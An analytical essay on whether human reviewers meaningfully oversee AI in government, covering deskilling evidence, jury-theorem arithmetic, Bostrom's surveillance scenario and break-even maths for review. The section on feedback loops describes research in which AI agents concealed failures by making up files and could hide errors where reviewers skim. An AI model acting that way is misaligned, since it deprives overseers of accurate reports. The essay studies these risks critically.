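Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues in a March 2026 article for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that a human in the loop whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. His main example is the Therac-25. He says that nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, and that when such people are in charge of weapons, the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because it creates "confidence without control".

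Some of his historical claims go beyond the record. He writes that the operator's presence "guaranteed" the Therac-25's safety, whereas Leveson and Turner describe a manufacturer that trusted its software. He also says operators restarted the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day, but the investigation's figure is about 40 faults on some days at one clinic.

His conclusion depends on what people would do if they knew that nobody was effectively checking. An army might then restrict its targeting system to ships on the open sea, or demand a second source before each strike. In that case a sham reviewer is worse than none, because the reviewer's presence removes the army's reason for caution. But a government determined to use the system anyway will kill fewer patients with an officer who catches 5 per cent of errors than with no officer, provided the officer does not add mistakes or encourage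 wider use.

### A bad role or a bad idea

Defenders of human review can reply that the fault in these cases lay in the particular jobs people were given. The Therac-25 operators had no instrument that could reveal an overdose, and Uber relied on its driver in place of automatic braking. Leveson and Turner write that operators cannot verify software without some means of detecting its errors. AECL's final corrections, which regulators and users pressed for, included readable messages, a full stop after any dose fault, a visible signal of the turntable's position and a hardware shutdown.

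People also discovered what was wrong. After the second accident at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Hager had time, measuring equipment and the authority to stop treatment, all of which the operator at the console largely lacked.

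This reply is strong against the claim that people are useless around machines, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to have an officer review 2,000 recommendations a day. Hager investigated after two accidents. He did not check every treatment, and a hospital that gave each one that much attention could treat very few patients. Organisations often buy automation to save the time that good review requires, so well-designed roles may stay rare even if they work. The reply also becomes impossible to refute if every failure counts as proof that the role was badly designed. Green treats the extent to which better design could help as an open empirical question, which seems right.

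A fair test would require defenders of human review to say in advance how much time, information and authority a reviewer needs, and what share of errors they expect that reviewer to catch. An organisation could then plant errors in ordinary work, about as rarely as real ones occur. If well-equipped reviewers catch most of them and hurried ones do not, the problem was how the reviewer's job was set up. If even well-equipped reviewers miss most of them when errors are rare, human review is a bad idea for that kind of work. The test would be expensive, because at one error in 10,000 and 200 reviews per person a day, 60 reviewers would need about five weeks to encounter 30 planted errors.

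Measuring how many errors reviewers catch is not enough to show whether review adds danger, because that also depends on how institutions act when they expect review to catch errors. Researchers could compare similar machines with and without operators to see which have more built-in safeguards, or check whether manufacturers make fewer repairs after accidents that investigators blame on an operator. They could also tell an agency that its reviewers stop only 30 per cent of an automated system's errors. If the agency then withdrew the system, that would be good evidence for Green's claim that the promise of review had kept it in use.

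## The gamble on a state that protects us and AI that advises it

An agency that withdraws a faulty AI system goes back to relying on its officials, who may be no better. Governments misjudge wars, epidemics and financial crises without AI, and some of those mistakes kill far more people than a faulty radiation machine could. Refusing AI advice is therefore also a risk. Runciman ends *The Handover* by describing what people might gain from a state with better judgement.

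### The closing passage

The closing lines, which Donoghue quotes in Open Letters Review, contain the hope that people kept safe by the state might make it smarter and so safer still, and the warning that when this goes wrong, "it really goes wrong". Donoghue calls the passage a string of "deepities", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for remarks that sound more profound than they are, and jokes that he cannot tell which possibility readers are supposed to watch out for. This seems unfair, because the lines describe a feedback loop in which safety and good judgement reinforce each other, and the danger is that a decline in one will weaken the other.

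The passage leaves out AI and also doesn't explain how the state would benefit from what people learn. In a line quoted in *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman answers that the state consists of people, so "once the people get better at coming up with answers", the state should get better too. The gamble on AI extends this idea, since perhaps people can also make the state smarter by building machines that learn. Runciman is wary of this. In his introduction, he asks who would come to the rescue if the state's power "were allied to the power of the computer" in ways that people could not control.

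### The upward loop

Imagine that a new virus reaches a country that has been at peace for decades. The country has good universities and laboratories, and its scientists have built AI systems that analyse medical records. The analysis shows the health ministry that people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms. The ministry starts testing travellers who feel well, the outbreak stays small, and the laboratories stay open to study the next virus. The country's security has allowed people to learn and build, their work has improved a public decision, and that decision has preserved the country's security.

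Security helps people learn only if they are free to do so. North Korea has had no war on its soil since 1953, but scientists who are afraid to report bad news will do little to improve its government's decisions. Runciman supports this step by noting that life expectancy more than doubled and education stopped being an elite privilege as modern states and corporations spread. He admits that people also credit the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck, so this history does not show how much security contributed.

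Danger can also make states inventive. In his conversation with Lewis, Runciman called war "the great engine of innovation", because a state that fears for its existence will pay for projects that would get the head of a company fired. He said the American state wasted more money in the Second World War than any organisation in history, but that this spending and the Cold War also produced the internet. Still, being inventive under threat doesn't mean a state will judge well when to fight.

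Advice improves public decisions only if it is sound and officials can act on it. A ministry that gets the right advice about a virus but takes a year to buy tests gains very little from it.

Better decisions preserve security only if the people in charge are trying to keep everyone safe. A government that gets better at pursuing its existing aims may get better at staying in office or conquering its neighbours. Eagleton's question in the New Statesman about who counts as "we" also applies here, because a state can protect its citizens by making foreigners less safe.

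If each of the three steps worked four times out of five, the whole loop would work only about half the time. But a country still has some of what it prepared after each failure, so a ministry that bought tests too late for one epidemic may have them ready for the next.

### When many advisers are better than one

Hobbes thought people were stupider in groups. In 1785 Condorcet worked out when a group would be wiser than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains his result for a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100 per cent.

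Say the health ministry asks three advisers whether the virus spreads before symptoms appear, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of those cases has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. For any odd number *n* of advisers who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

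Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* advisers out of *n*.

The majority of eleven such advisers is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. A larger group outvotes its mistaken members more reliably, even though each adviser is no more accurate. Hobbes's view holds when people are more often wrong than right. If each of the eleven is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding similar advisers lowers that figure further.

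Now suppose that all the advisers use the same AI model, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and repeat its answer. The group is then right 80 per cent of the time, whatever its size. Eleven advisers do better this way than they would without the model (80 per cent instead of 75), but 101 do much worse (80 instead of 98). The two methods are about equally accurate with 17 advisers.

Even occasional copying makes the majority much less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. If each of the 101 advisers copies the AI a quarter of the time and otherwise judges alone, the majority is right only about 83 per cent of the time. When the AI is wrong, each adviser is right just 45 per cent of the time, so the majority will usually be wrong too.

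But the 98 per cent figure is too high for advisers who work without AI. Even if they never speak to one another, they read the same reports and learned the same methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but misleading evidence limits how accurate they can get. If everyone relies on the same laboratory test, and it points to the wrong answer in one outbreak out of ten, even a million advisers will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. Adding an AI that draws on different evidence could then help more than adding another hundred advisers.

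A shared model helps a small or poorly informed group, and may help a large one whose members would have made the same mistake anyway. It does the most harm when it replaces many people who looked at different evidence.

Relying on a shared AI model can also make a catastrophic error more likely while reducing the average number of errors. Suppose ten countries each ask a separate panel of eleven independent advisers about the virus. On average, two or three countries get the answer wrong, and the chance that all ten do is about one in a million. If all ten instead rely on the same model, which is right 80 per cent of the time, the average falls to two, but one time in five every country is wrong at once and none has the outbreak under control. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time would reduce that chance to one in a hundred, which is still about 10,000 times the chance with separate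 panels.

A ministry could get some of the benefit of both methods. If its eleven advisers write down their answers before they see the model's, and the model's answer counts as four votes, the group is right about 84 per cent of the time. That is better than the advisers or the model alone, provided the model's mistakes are unrelated to the advisers'. This arithmetic applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a virus spreads before symptoms appear is such a question, but whether slowing it justifies closing schools for a year depends partly on what people value.

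### Technology that anyone could use to destroy a city

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery, instead of needing materials that are very hard to produce.

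He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. If one person in a million would do so, a country of 70 million would have 70 of them, and police who stopped 95 per cent would still miss three or four.

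Bostrom concludes that a vulnerable world would need extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. As an illustration of such policing, he imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who decides what to do. The officers would have the same trouble with rare events that all reviewers have. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers in the country of 70 million would look at 700 innocent people a day while trying to spot the 70 dangerous people. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it.

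Runciman describes a similar danger in a passage quoted by Engelsberg Ideas, in which "relatively unchanging human nature" is meeting "rapidly accelerating possibilities of technological havoc". But nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and a stronger national government would protect people from only some kinds of black ball. Another of Bostrom's scenarios is a weapon that rewards whichever country attacks first. Strengthening each rival state would not remove the temptation to strike first, which is why he also argues for global governance. Runciman told Lewis that the main threats to human survival (AI, climate change, engineered disease and nuclear war) are all in the hands of states and corporations. Bostrom's argument for a stronger state is therefore most persuasive for something like a virus that one person could make at home.

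### Governments that cannot carry out their decisions

Many governments pass laws and then fail to implement them. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals and argues that advanced democracies have lost much of it. She says this is partly because officials at each level of a hierarchy choose the safest reading of the rules from above, so a flexible law becomes rigid by the time it reaches the people who do the work.

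Her main example is the US law on the security of government software. Teams are supposed to choose the relevant protective measures from a list of about 300, but officials routinely make them implement all 300. This can add months or years and leaves less time for testing, so the software ends up less secure. Several layers of managers have to approve a launch. Most of them cannot tell which measures matter, and any one of them can block the team's plan.

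Each of those managers is a human in the loop, and their mistaken overrides add up. If eight people must sign off on a plan and each independently approves 90 per cent of sound plans, only 43 per cent of sound plans go ahead.

Hiring has the same problem. Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a 2017 contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software, and the team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. The personnel office rejected him because its reviewer did not see how the programming tools on his résumé matched the job description. It advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. The Pentagon hired him only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

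Pahlka feared that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would go the same way. It called for public consultation, studies of the effects on different groups, and a right to appeal or opt out. She considers these reasonable on paper, but the usual consultation process for federal rules takes four years on average, by which time the technology would be long outdated. The order also seemed to cover the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s, and it is hard to see how anyone could opt out of those. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but her broader argument that agencies should weigh the risks of leaving things as they are against the risks of using AI still applies.

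She thinks cutting rules would not be enough, because agencies also need people who understand their own operations. When she worked with California's unemployment agency in 2020, a colleague told her that none of its 5,000 staff understood how all its computer systems worked together. Such an agency would struggle to tell good AI advice from bad. Her best example of competence is a free tax-filing tool that an in-house team at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) built. In a survey of its users, 86 per cent said it had increased their trust in the IRS. The government has since dropped the tool, so agencies can lose capacity quickly even when people like the results.

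Pahlka's examples show how a government can waste good advice. They are weaker evidence that AI would make a government more capable, because the tax tool, as far as she knows, did not use AI.

### Preparing before the pace increases

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, gives a reason to improve government soon. It argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions would speed up much less. It illustrates this with the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

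The paper recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decisions now, including ones that help people work out what is true, negotiate agreements and get advice. It also recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to advanced AI in government. Both take time, and a government facing several crises will have little to spare. But the paper predicts that human thinking and institutional schedules will limit how fast people can make good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. AI could compare a hundred ceasefire proposals in a minute, but a cabinet would still have to read the best ones and agree on one.

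If every government bought its advice from the same one or two companies, the governments might all make the same mistake, as in the virus example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties in order to prevent an extreme concentration of power. That could also keep advice varied, but only if the competing models make different mistakes.

### A state strong enough to commit a catastrophe

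A state that could stop every home-made virus could also do terrible things to its own people. It could use the surveillance that detects hidden laboratories to find dissidents, and its power to seal off an infected city to starve a rebellious one. Better advice would make it more effective at all of these. Runciman accepts much of this objection. He told Lewis that the modern state has made people richer and healthier, but has also created the worst wars in history and is capable of genocide.

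Defenders of the gamble can reply that weak states are dangerous too. Runciman explained to Lewis that because Hobbes was writing just after the Thirty Years War, he thought powerful states could not make the world more dangerous than it already was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* adds that individual rights and the rule of law have historically depended on strong central governments that could tax and administer.

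The reply is right about weak states, but Hobbes's comparison no longer works because several rulers can now kill a large share of humanity in an afternoon, which no ruler could do in 1651. The Foundation for American Innovation also expects AI to upset the technological balance that made liberal democracy possible, so the good record of some strong states may not last.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on risks that nobody can measure. Suppose a stronger state would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by private individuals from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If a catastrophe caused by the state would be equally bad, the stronger state would be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of one by less than 0.9 percentage points. Someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears tyranny could estimate these risks very differently, and there is no record of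 past cases that would settle the disagreement.

Runciman argues that the outcome depends on how people design the institutions that control the state and AI. Smith reads *The Handover* as saying that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI, but notes that both are already using AI in ways that undermine freedom. People would therefore have to reform states and corporations while relying on them to control AI. Runciman borrows the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for the conditions in which states and corporations keep each other in balance. That balance will be harder to maintain if a state's judgement depends on the companies it is supposed to restrain.

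Some ways of strengthening a state are much safer than others. Hiring a good engineer or paying benefits on time adds little to a government's power to hurt people, whereas Bostrom's monitoring system would add a great deal. Pahlka's reforms are therefore the better choice, at least until somebody invents what Bostrom calls a "black ball" technology. Even her reforms could do harm if they removed the wrong approvals, because officials who can needlessly block a website may also be able to block an unjust mass arrest. A government could drop most of the approvals it requires to launch software while keeping all those it requires to detain people.

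## How the gamble can go wrong

Requiring an official to approve every mass arrest gives little protection if the official can no longer judge a case without the computer. Runciman's doubts about the gamble cover this kind of decline. When the arrangement fails, "We get stupider; the state gets more dangerous," he writes in the closing lines quoted by Open Letters Review.

These two problems can make each other worse. In the earlier example, a health ministry's AI found that a virus spreads before symptoms appear. The ministry's epidemiologists used to read hospital records themselves. If they now read only the AI's summaries, they will get slower at noticing when a summary is wrong. Ministers will then have less reason to listen to them and will leave more to the AI, so the epidemiologists will practise even less. The ministry will still have the power to close borders and confine people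 to their homes.

In a passage on Loose Wire Blog, Runciman warns that if the state gets its intelligence from autonomous machines, people will be "joining its mindless power with non-human ways of reasoning", and will probably lose out. Until now the state has relied on officials' judgement, so other people could usually understand even its worst decisions. In his conversation with Lewis, he said AI appeals to states and corporations because it is efficient, by which they mean it removes human error. But people learned to spot a machine's errors through practice, which they lose when a government removes them to eliminate their own errors.

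The blog's reply is that machines already do much of the work of government, including managing traffic, grading students and deciding visas. This is some evidence that the combination need not end in disaster, but it is weak because a war can't be reversed on appeal the way a wrong grade usually can.

### Skills that people stop using

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because they have left the task to a machine. Runciman finds an early version of the idea in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a man who writes his engagements in a pocketbook has handed over part of his brain. Runciman says the same of his phone, because if he loses it for an hour, he cannot remember what it held. Losing a list of appointments is a nuisance, but an operator who has forgotten how to run a chemical plant can do serious damage.

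In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge noticed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Both jobs depend on skills that operators used to keep up by running the plant every day.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After watching for long enough without controlling the plant, the experienced operator performs like the beginner. If the readings then look odd, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is failing or the last adjustment was too strong. This loss of skill matters because people take over only when something has already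 gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing in the past hour. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do that.

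Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening on it. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

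The decline may take a generation to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The health ministry could likewise oversee its AI well only until its older epidemiologists retire. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the ability to sense that something is missing. A lawyer who has never drafted a contract may never have had that ability.

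Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. A finance department would understandably resist spending money on operators who seem to have little to do. Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists already knew about skill and attention, and did not measure how fast operators' performance declined at any plant. One anecdote in the paper suggests that people may resist deskilling. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control.

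### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known recent measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using such a system for some patients. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

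The share of these 1,443 patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be slight or very large. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

These doctors were finding growths themselves, not checking the AI's answers, so the study did not measure a catch rate. But a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas will probably also miss more of those that the AI misses.

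The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might have had a similar effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classifies the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

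Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have lost a habit instead. Other researchers have found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it, and doctors who get used to looking less might keep doing so when the AI is off.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 suggests that any effect of AI on doctors' skills is temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without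 it. For the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 per cent. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during those months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people go back to working alone. That would help a hospital more than it would help in an emergency, when there is no time for reviewers to get back into practice.

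The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. These doctors were still learning, and on average about 17 months separated their first phase from their last, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed that study as a reassuring signal. The evidence from colonoscopy so far is that doctors may perform worse without AI during periods when they rely on it, with little sign of lasting damage.

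### Machines that learn from their reviewers

Reviewers can also change the machine they review. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested a simple case in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They asked people whether the faces in a group looked, on average, more happy or more sad. People leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI trained on their answers leaned further towards "sad", and new participants who saw its answers became more biased themselves. Their bias grew more than when people interacted with other people, and they were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

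Accurate AI improved people's judgements in the same series of experiments, so the loop can also help. These were short laboratory tasks, and we can't infer from them how large the effect would be among officials who work with one system for years. But they show that when a person and a machine learn from each other, both can end up further from the truth than the person was at the start.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that something similar could happen when people supervise AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, people stop reading them closely before approving them. Programmers, for instance, come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. Developers often train and evaluate agents on people's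 responses. If developers count a tired person's approval as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve.

Suppose an agent can write two kinds of briefing for a minister. One lists the agent's doubts and takes twenty minutes to read, and officials approve it 80 per cent of the time. The other is short and confident but leaves out a serious problem, and they approve it 95 per cent of the time. Training the agent on these approvals will push it towards the second kind, even though nobody asked it to hide anything. Officials will then see fewer doubts, get less practice at weighing them, and approve briefings even more readily.

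Mitchell and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, citing research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by making up files. An agent that could predict which parts of its work a reviewer would skip could hide its failures there. Reviewers might then catch fewer errors even if they had lost no skill.

Nobody has yet measured this loop from end to end. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop, and their paper proposes remedies but presents no experiment. There is evidence for some of the links, such as people's preference for agreeable AI over more critical AI. But the loop operates only where developers reward approval without checking whether it was deserved. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. That weakens this loop, but it also means that human reviewers correct the models less.

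### Better machines and worse reviewers

If an AI improves while its reviewers decline, the number of errors that get through can rise before it falls. The following example is an illustration with assumed numbers. An AI errs in 10 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, so 2 per cent of cases end in an error that nobody stops. Each year the AI's error rate falls by a fifth, and so does the reviewers' catch rate. After *t* years, the share of cases with a missed error is

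10% × 0.8ᵗ × (1 − 0.8ᵗ⁺¹).

The last column of the table adds the assumption that the average harm done by a missed error grows by 25 per cent a year.

| Year | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Missed errors, share of all cases | Expected harm if stakes grow 25% a year (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 80% | 2.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 64% | 2.9% | 180 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 51% | 3.1% | 244 |
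| 4 | 4.1% | 33% | 2.8% | 336 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 21% | 2.1% | 395 |
| 7 | 2.1% | 17% | 1.7% | 416 |

Missed errors rise to 3.1 per cent by year two and do not fall below 2 per cent until year seven. A ministry that tracked only the AI's accuracy would see steady improvement throughout. Even in year seven, about four times as many errors get through as would if the reviewers had kept their skills.

The share of missed errors rises because these reviewers were good to begin with. If they had caught only 30 per cent of errors at the start, the share would have fallen in the first year, from 7.0 to 6.1 per cent. Deskilling therefore does the most harm where human review was working.

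The result is worse if the stakes of each decision grow, as they might if the ministry used the AI first to schedule inspections, then to allocate vaccines and eventually to decide when to seal off a city. If stakes grow by 10 per cent a year, expected harm doubles by year four and stays above its starting level until year 13. At 25 per cent a year, the growth in stakes exactly cancels the AI's improvement, and expected harm keeps climbing towards five times its starting level.

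An emergency could have the same effect overnight. Suppose that in year seven a new kind of virus makes the AI's training out of date and pushes its error rate back up to 10 per cent. The reviewers catch only 17 per cent of errors, so 8.3 per cent of cases go wrong, compared with 2 per cent when the AI was new. In this example, the ministry makes fewer mistakes in ordinary years than it did at first, but far more in an emergency, when they matter most.

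The example leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly override the AI, which might become rarer as reviewers defer to it more often. It also assumes that reviewers' skill declines at a steady rate, but the colonoscopy studies suggest it might drop early and then recover with practice.

### Whether people adapt and AI outruns the loss

People have given up many skills to tools without much harm. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that authorising them requires following a long plan as it unfolds. They add that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up.

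How quickly people discover their mistakes seems at least as important. Someone who trusts a bad search result often finds out the same day, and trusts the next one a little less. But as Kasneci and Kasneci warned, severe failures may be too rare to correct misplaced trust. Adaptation therefore works well for frequent, small errors but poorly for disasters.

The other reply is that the AI may improve so quickly that the loss of skill hardly matters. In the example, its error rate would have to fall by about 44 per cent in the first year to stop missed errors from rising. Some AI systems have improved faster than that. The World Economic Forum, in its article warning about deskilling, reports that the best score on a test of doctoral-level science questions rose from 39 per cent in late 2023 to about 94 per cent in 2026. The share of wrong answers fell from 61 to about 6 per cent, which is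 a drop of more than half each year on average. If the AI in the example halved its errors every year, missed errors would fall to 1.8 per cent after one year and 1.2 per cent after two.

AI assistance can also be worth having even if doctors lose some skill by using it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Those patients came from different hospitals than the ones in the Polish study, so one cannot simply subtract the Polish loss from this gain. Still, a hospital whose AI nearly always works may reasonably accept that its doctors will be a little worse when it fails.

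This reply seems right for most everyday decisions. It is weaker for a state's largest decisions, partly because wars resemble one another far less than exam questions do. Governments are also likely to trust AI with more as it improves. If the error rate halves each year but officials hand over decisions that matter twice as much, expected harm grows exactly as it does in the table's last column.

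### A state that can do without its people

Even an AI that never made a mistake could leave people with less control over the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover by hostile machines. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people's work. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.

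Even a selfish government has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly content if it raises most of its money from taxes on wages. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax instead, and machines did the policing and paperwork, schools and clinics would bring in much less revenue. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would have less to fear from a general strike.

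Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone trying to seize power, unlike Forethought's coup scenarios, in which machines replace the officials who might refuse an order. Each ministry could replace its staff with machines for sensible reasons, and each voter might welcome the lower taxes.

Deskilling would make this harder to reverse, because the health ministry could not easily go back to relying on epidemiologists who had forgotten how to do the work. People would then be less capable and have less power over the state that was supposed to protect them.

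Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on taxpayers. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, which fits the argument. But they also spend heavily on schools and hospitals, so a ruler who does not need people's taxes may still look after them. Norway has large oil revenues and its government still answers to voters, though it was a democracy long before it found the oil. Even oil states need human soldiers and police, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

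*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness in the scenarios, because millions of people losing their incomes would probably not wait quietly until they had also lost their influence. They could vote for limits on AI or stop work in the industries that still needed them. An interruption could also go badly if a frightened government used its new machines against protesters.

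The earlier people noticed, the better they could resist. While the state still relies on taxes on their wages and on their work in its ministries, they can bargain for legal limits on what it may do with AI. They would have much less bargaining power if they waited until machines had taken over most of that work.

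## Whether reviewers stop more errors than they add

Laws that limit a government's use of AI often require an official to approve each decision. This reduces mistakes only if officials stop more of the AI's errors than they add. Whether they do depends heavily on how accurate the AI already is.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. An official reviews every claim, catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its right decisions. The official misses 500 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and overrides 270 of the 9,000 right ones, so the office makes 770 mistakes instead of 1,000.

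Now suppose the supplier improves the system until it gets only 1 per cent of claims wrong, while the official works exactly as before. The official misses 50 of the 100 wrong decisions and wrongly changes 3 per cent of the 9,900 right ones, which adds 297 mistakes. The office makes 347 mistakes in total, compared with 100 if it had used the system alone.

With *e* again for the machine's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the rate of wrong overrides, the share of decisions that are wrong after review is

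*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

The errors left after review are those the reviewer misses plus those the reviewer adds. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate, *e*, equals *w* / (*c* + *w*), where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides. If *c* is 50 per cent and *w* is 3 per cent, the break-even error rate is about 5.7 per cent. If the AI makes only 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, even a reviewer who caught all of them would do more harm than good, because the reviewer would add about 300. Cutting wrong overrides from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent would be enough for review to help, because the reviewer would then catch 50 errors and add about 30.

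These totals give every mistake equal weight. In the second example the official makes 297 wrong overrides and stops 50 errors, or about six wrong overrides for each error stopped. Review is still worth having if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong override. The general threshold is *w* × (1 − *e*) / (*c* × *e*), and it rises to about 60 if the machine errs only once in a thousand cases. Review of recommended military strikes could easily meet the threshold, since hitting a clinic is far worse than leaving a command post standing for another day, but review of parking fines could not, because wrongly cancelling a fine does about as much harm as wrongly issuing one.

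The calculation assumes that the reviewer's two rates stay the same as the machine improves, which is doubtful. A better machine's remaining errors may be harder to see, and automation bias may lower both the catch rate and the number of wrong overrides. The formula also fits yes-or-no decisions best, because rejecting a wrong answer to an open question doesn't supply the right one. It leaves out the reviewer's time. The six-to-one threshold also assumes that harm doesn't vary from one missed error to another, or from one wrong override to another. That assumption is tolerable for benefit claims but not where disasters are possible.

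### Experiments up to 2023

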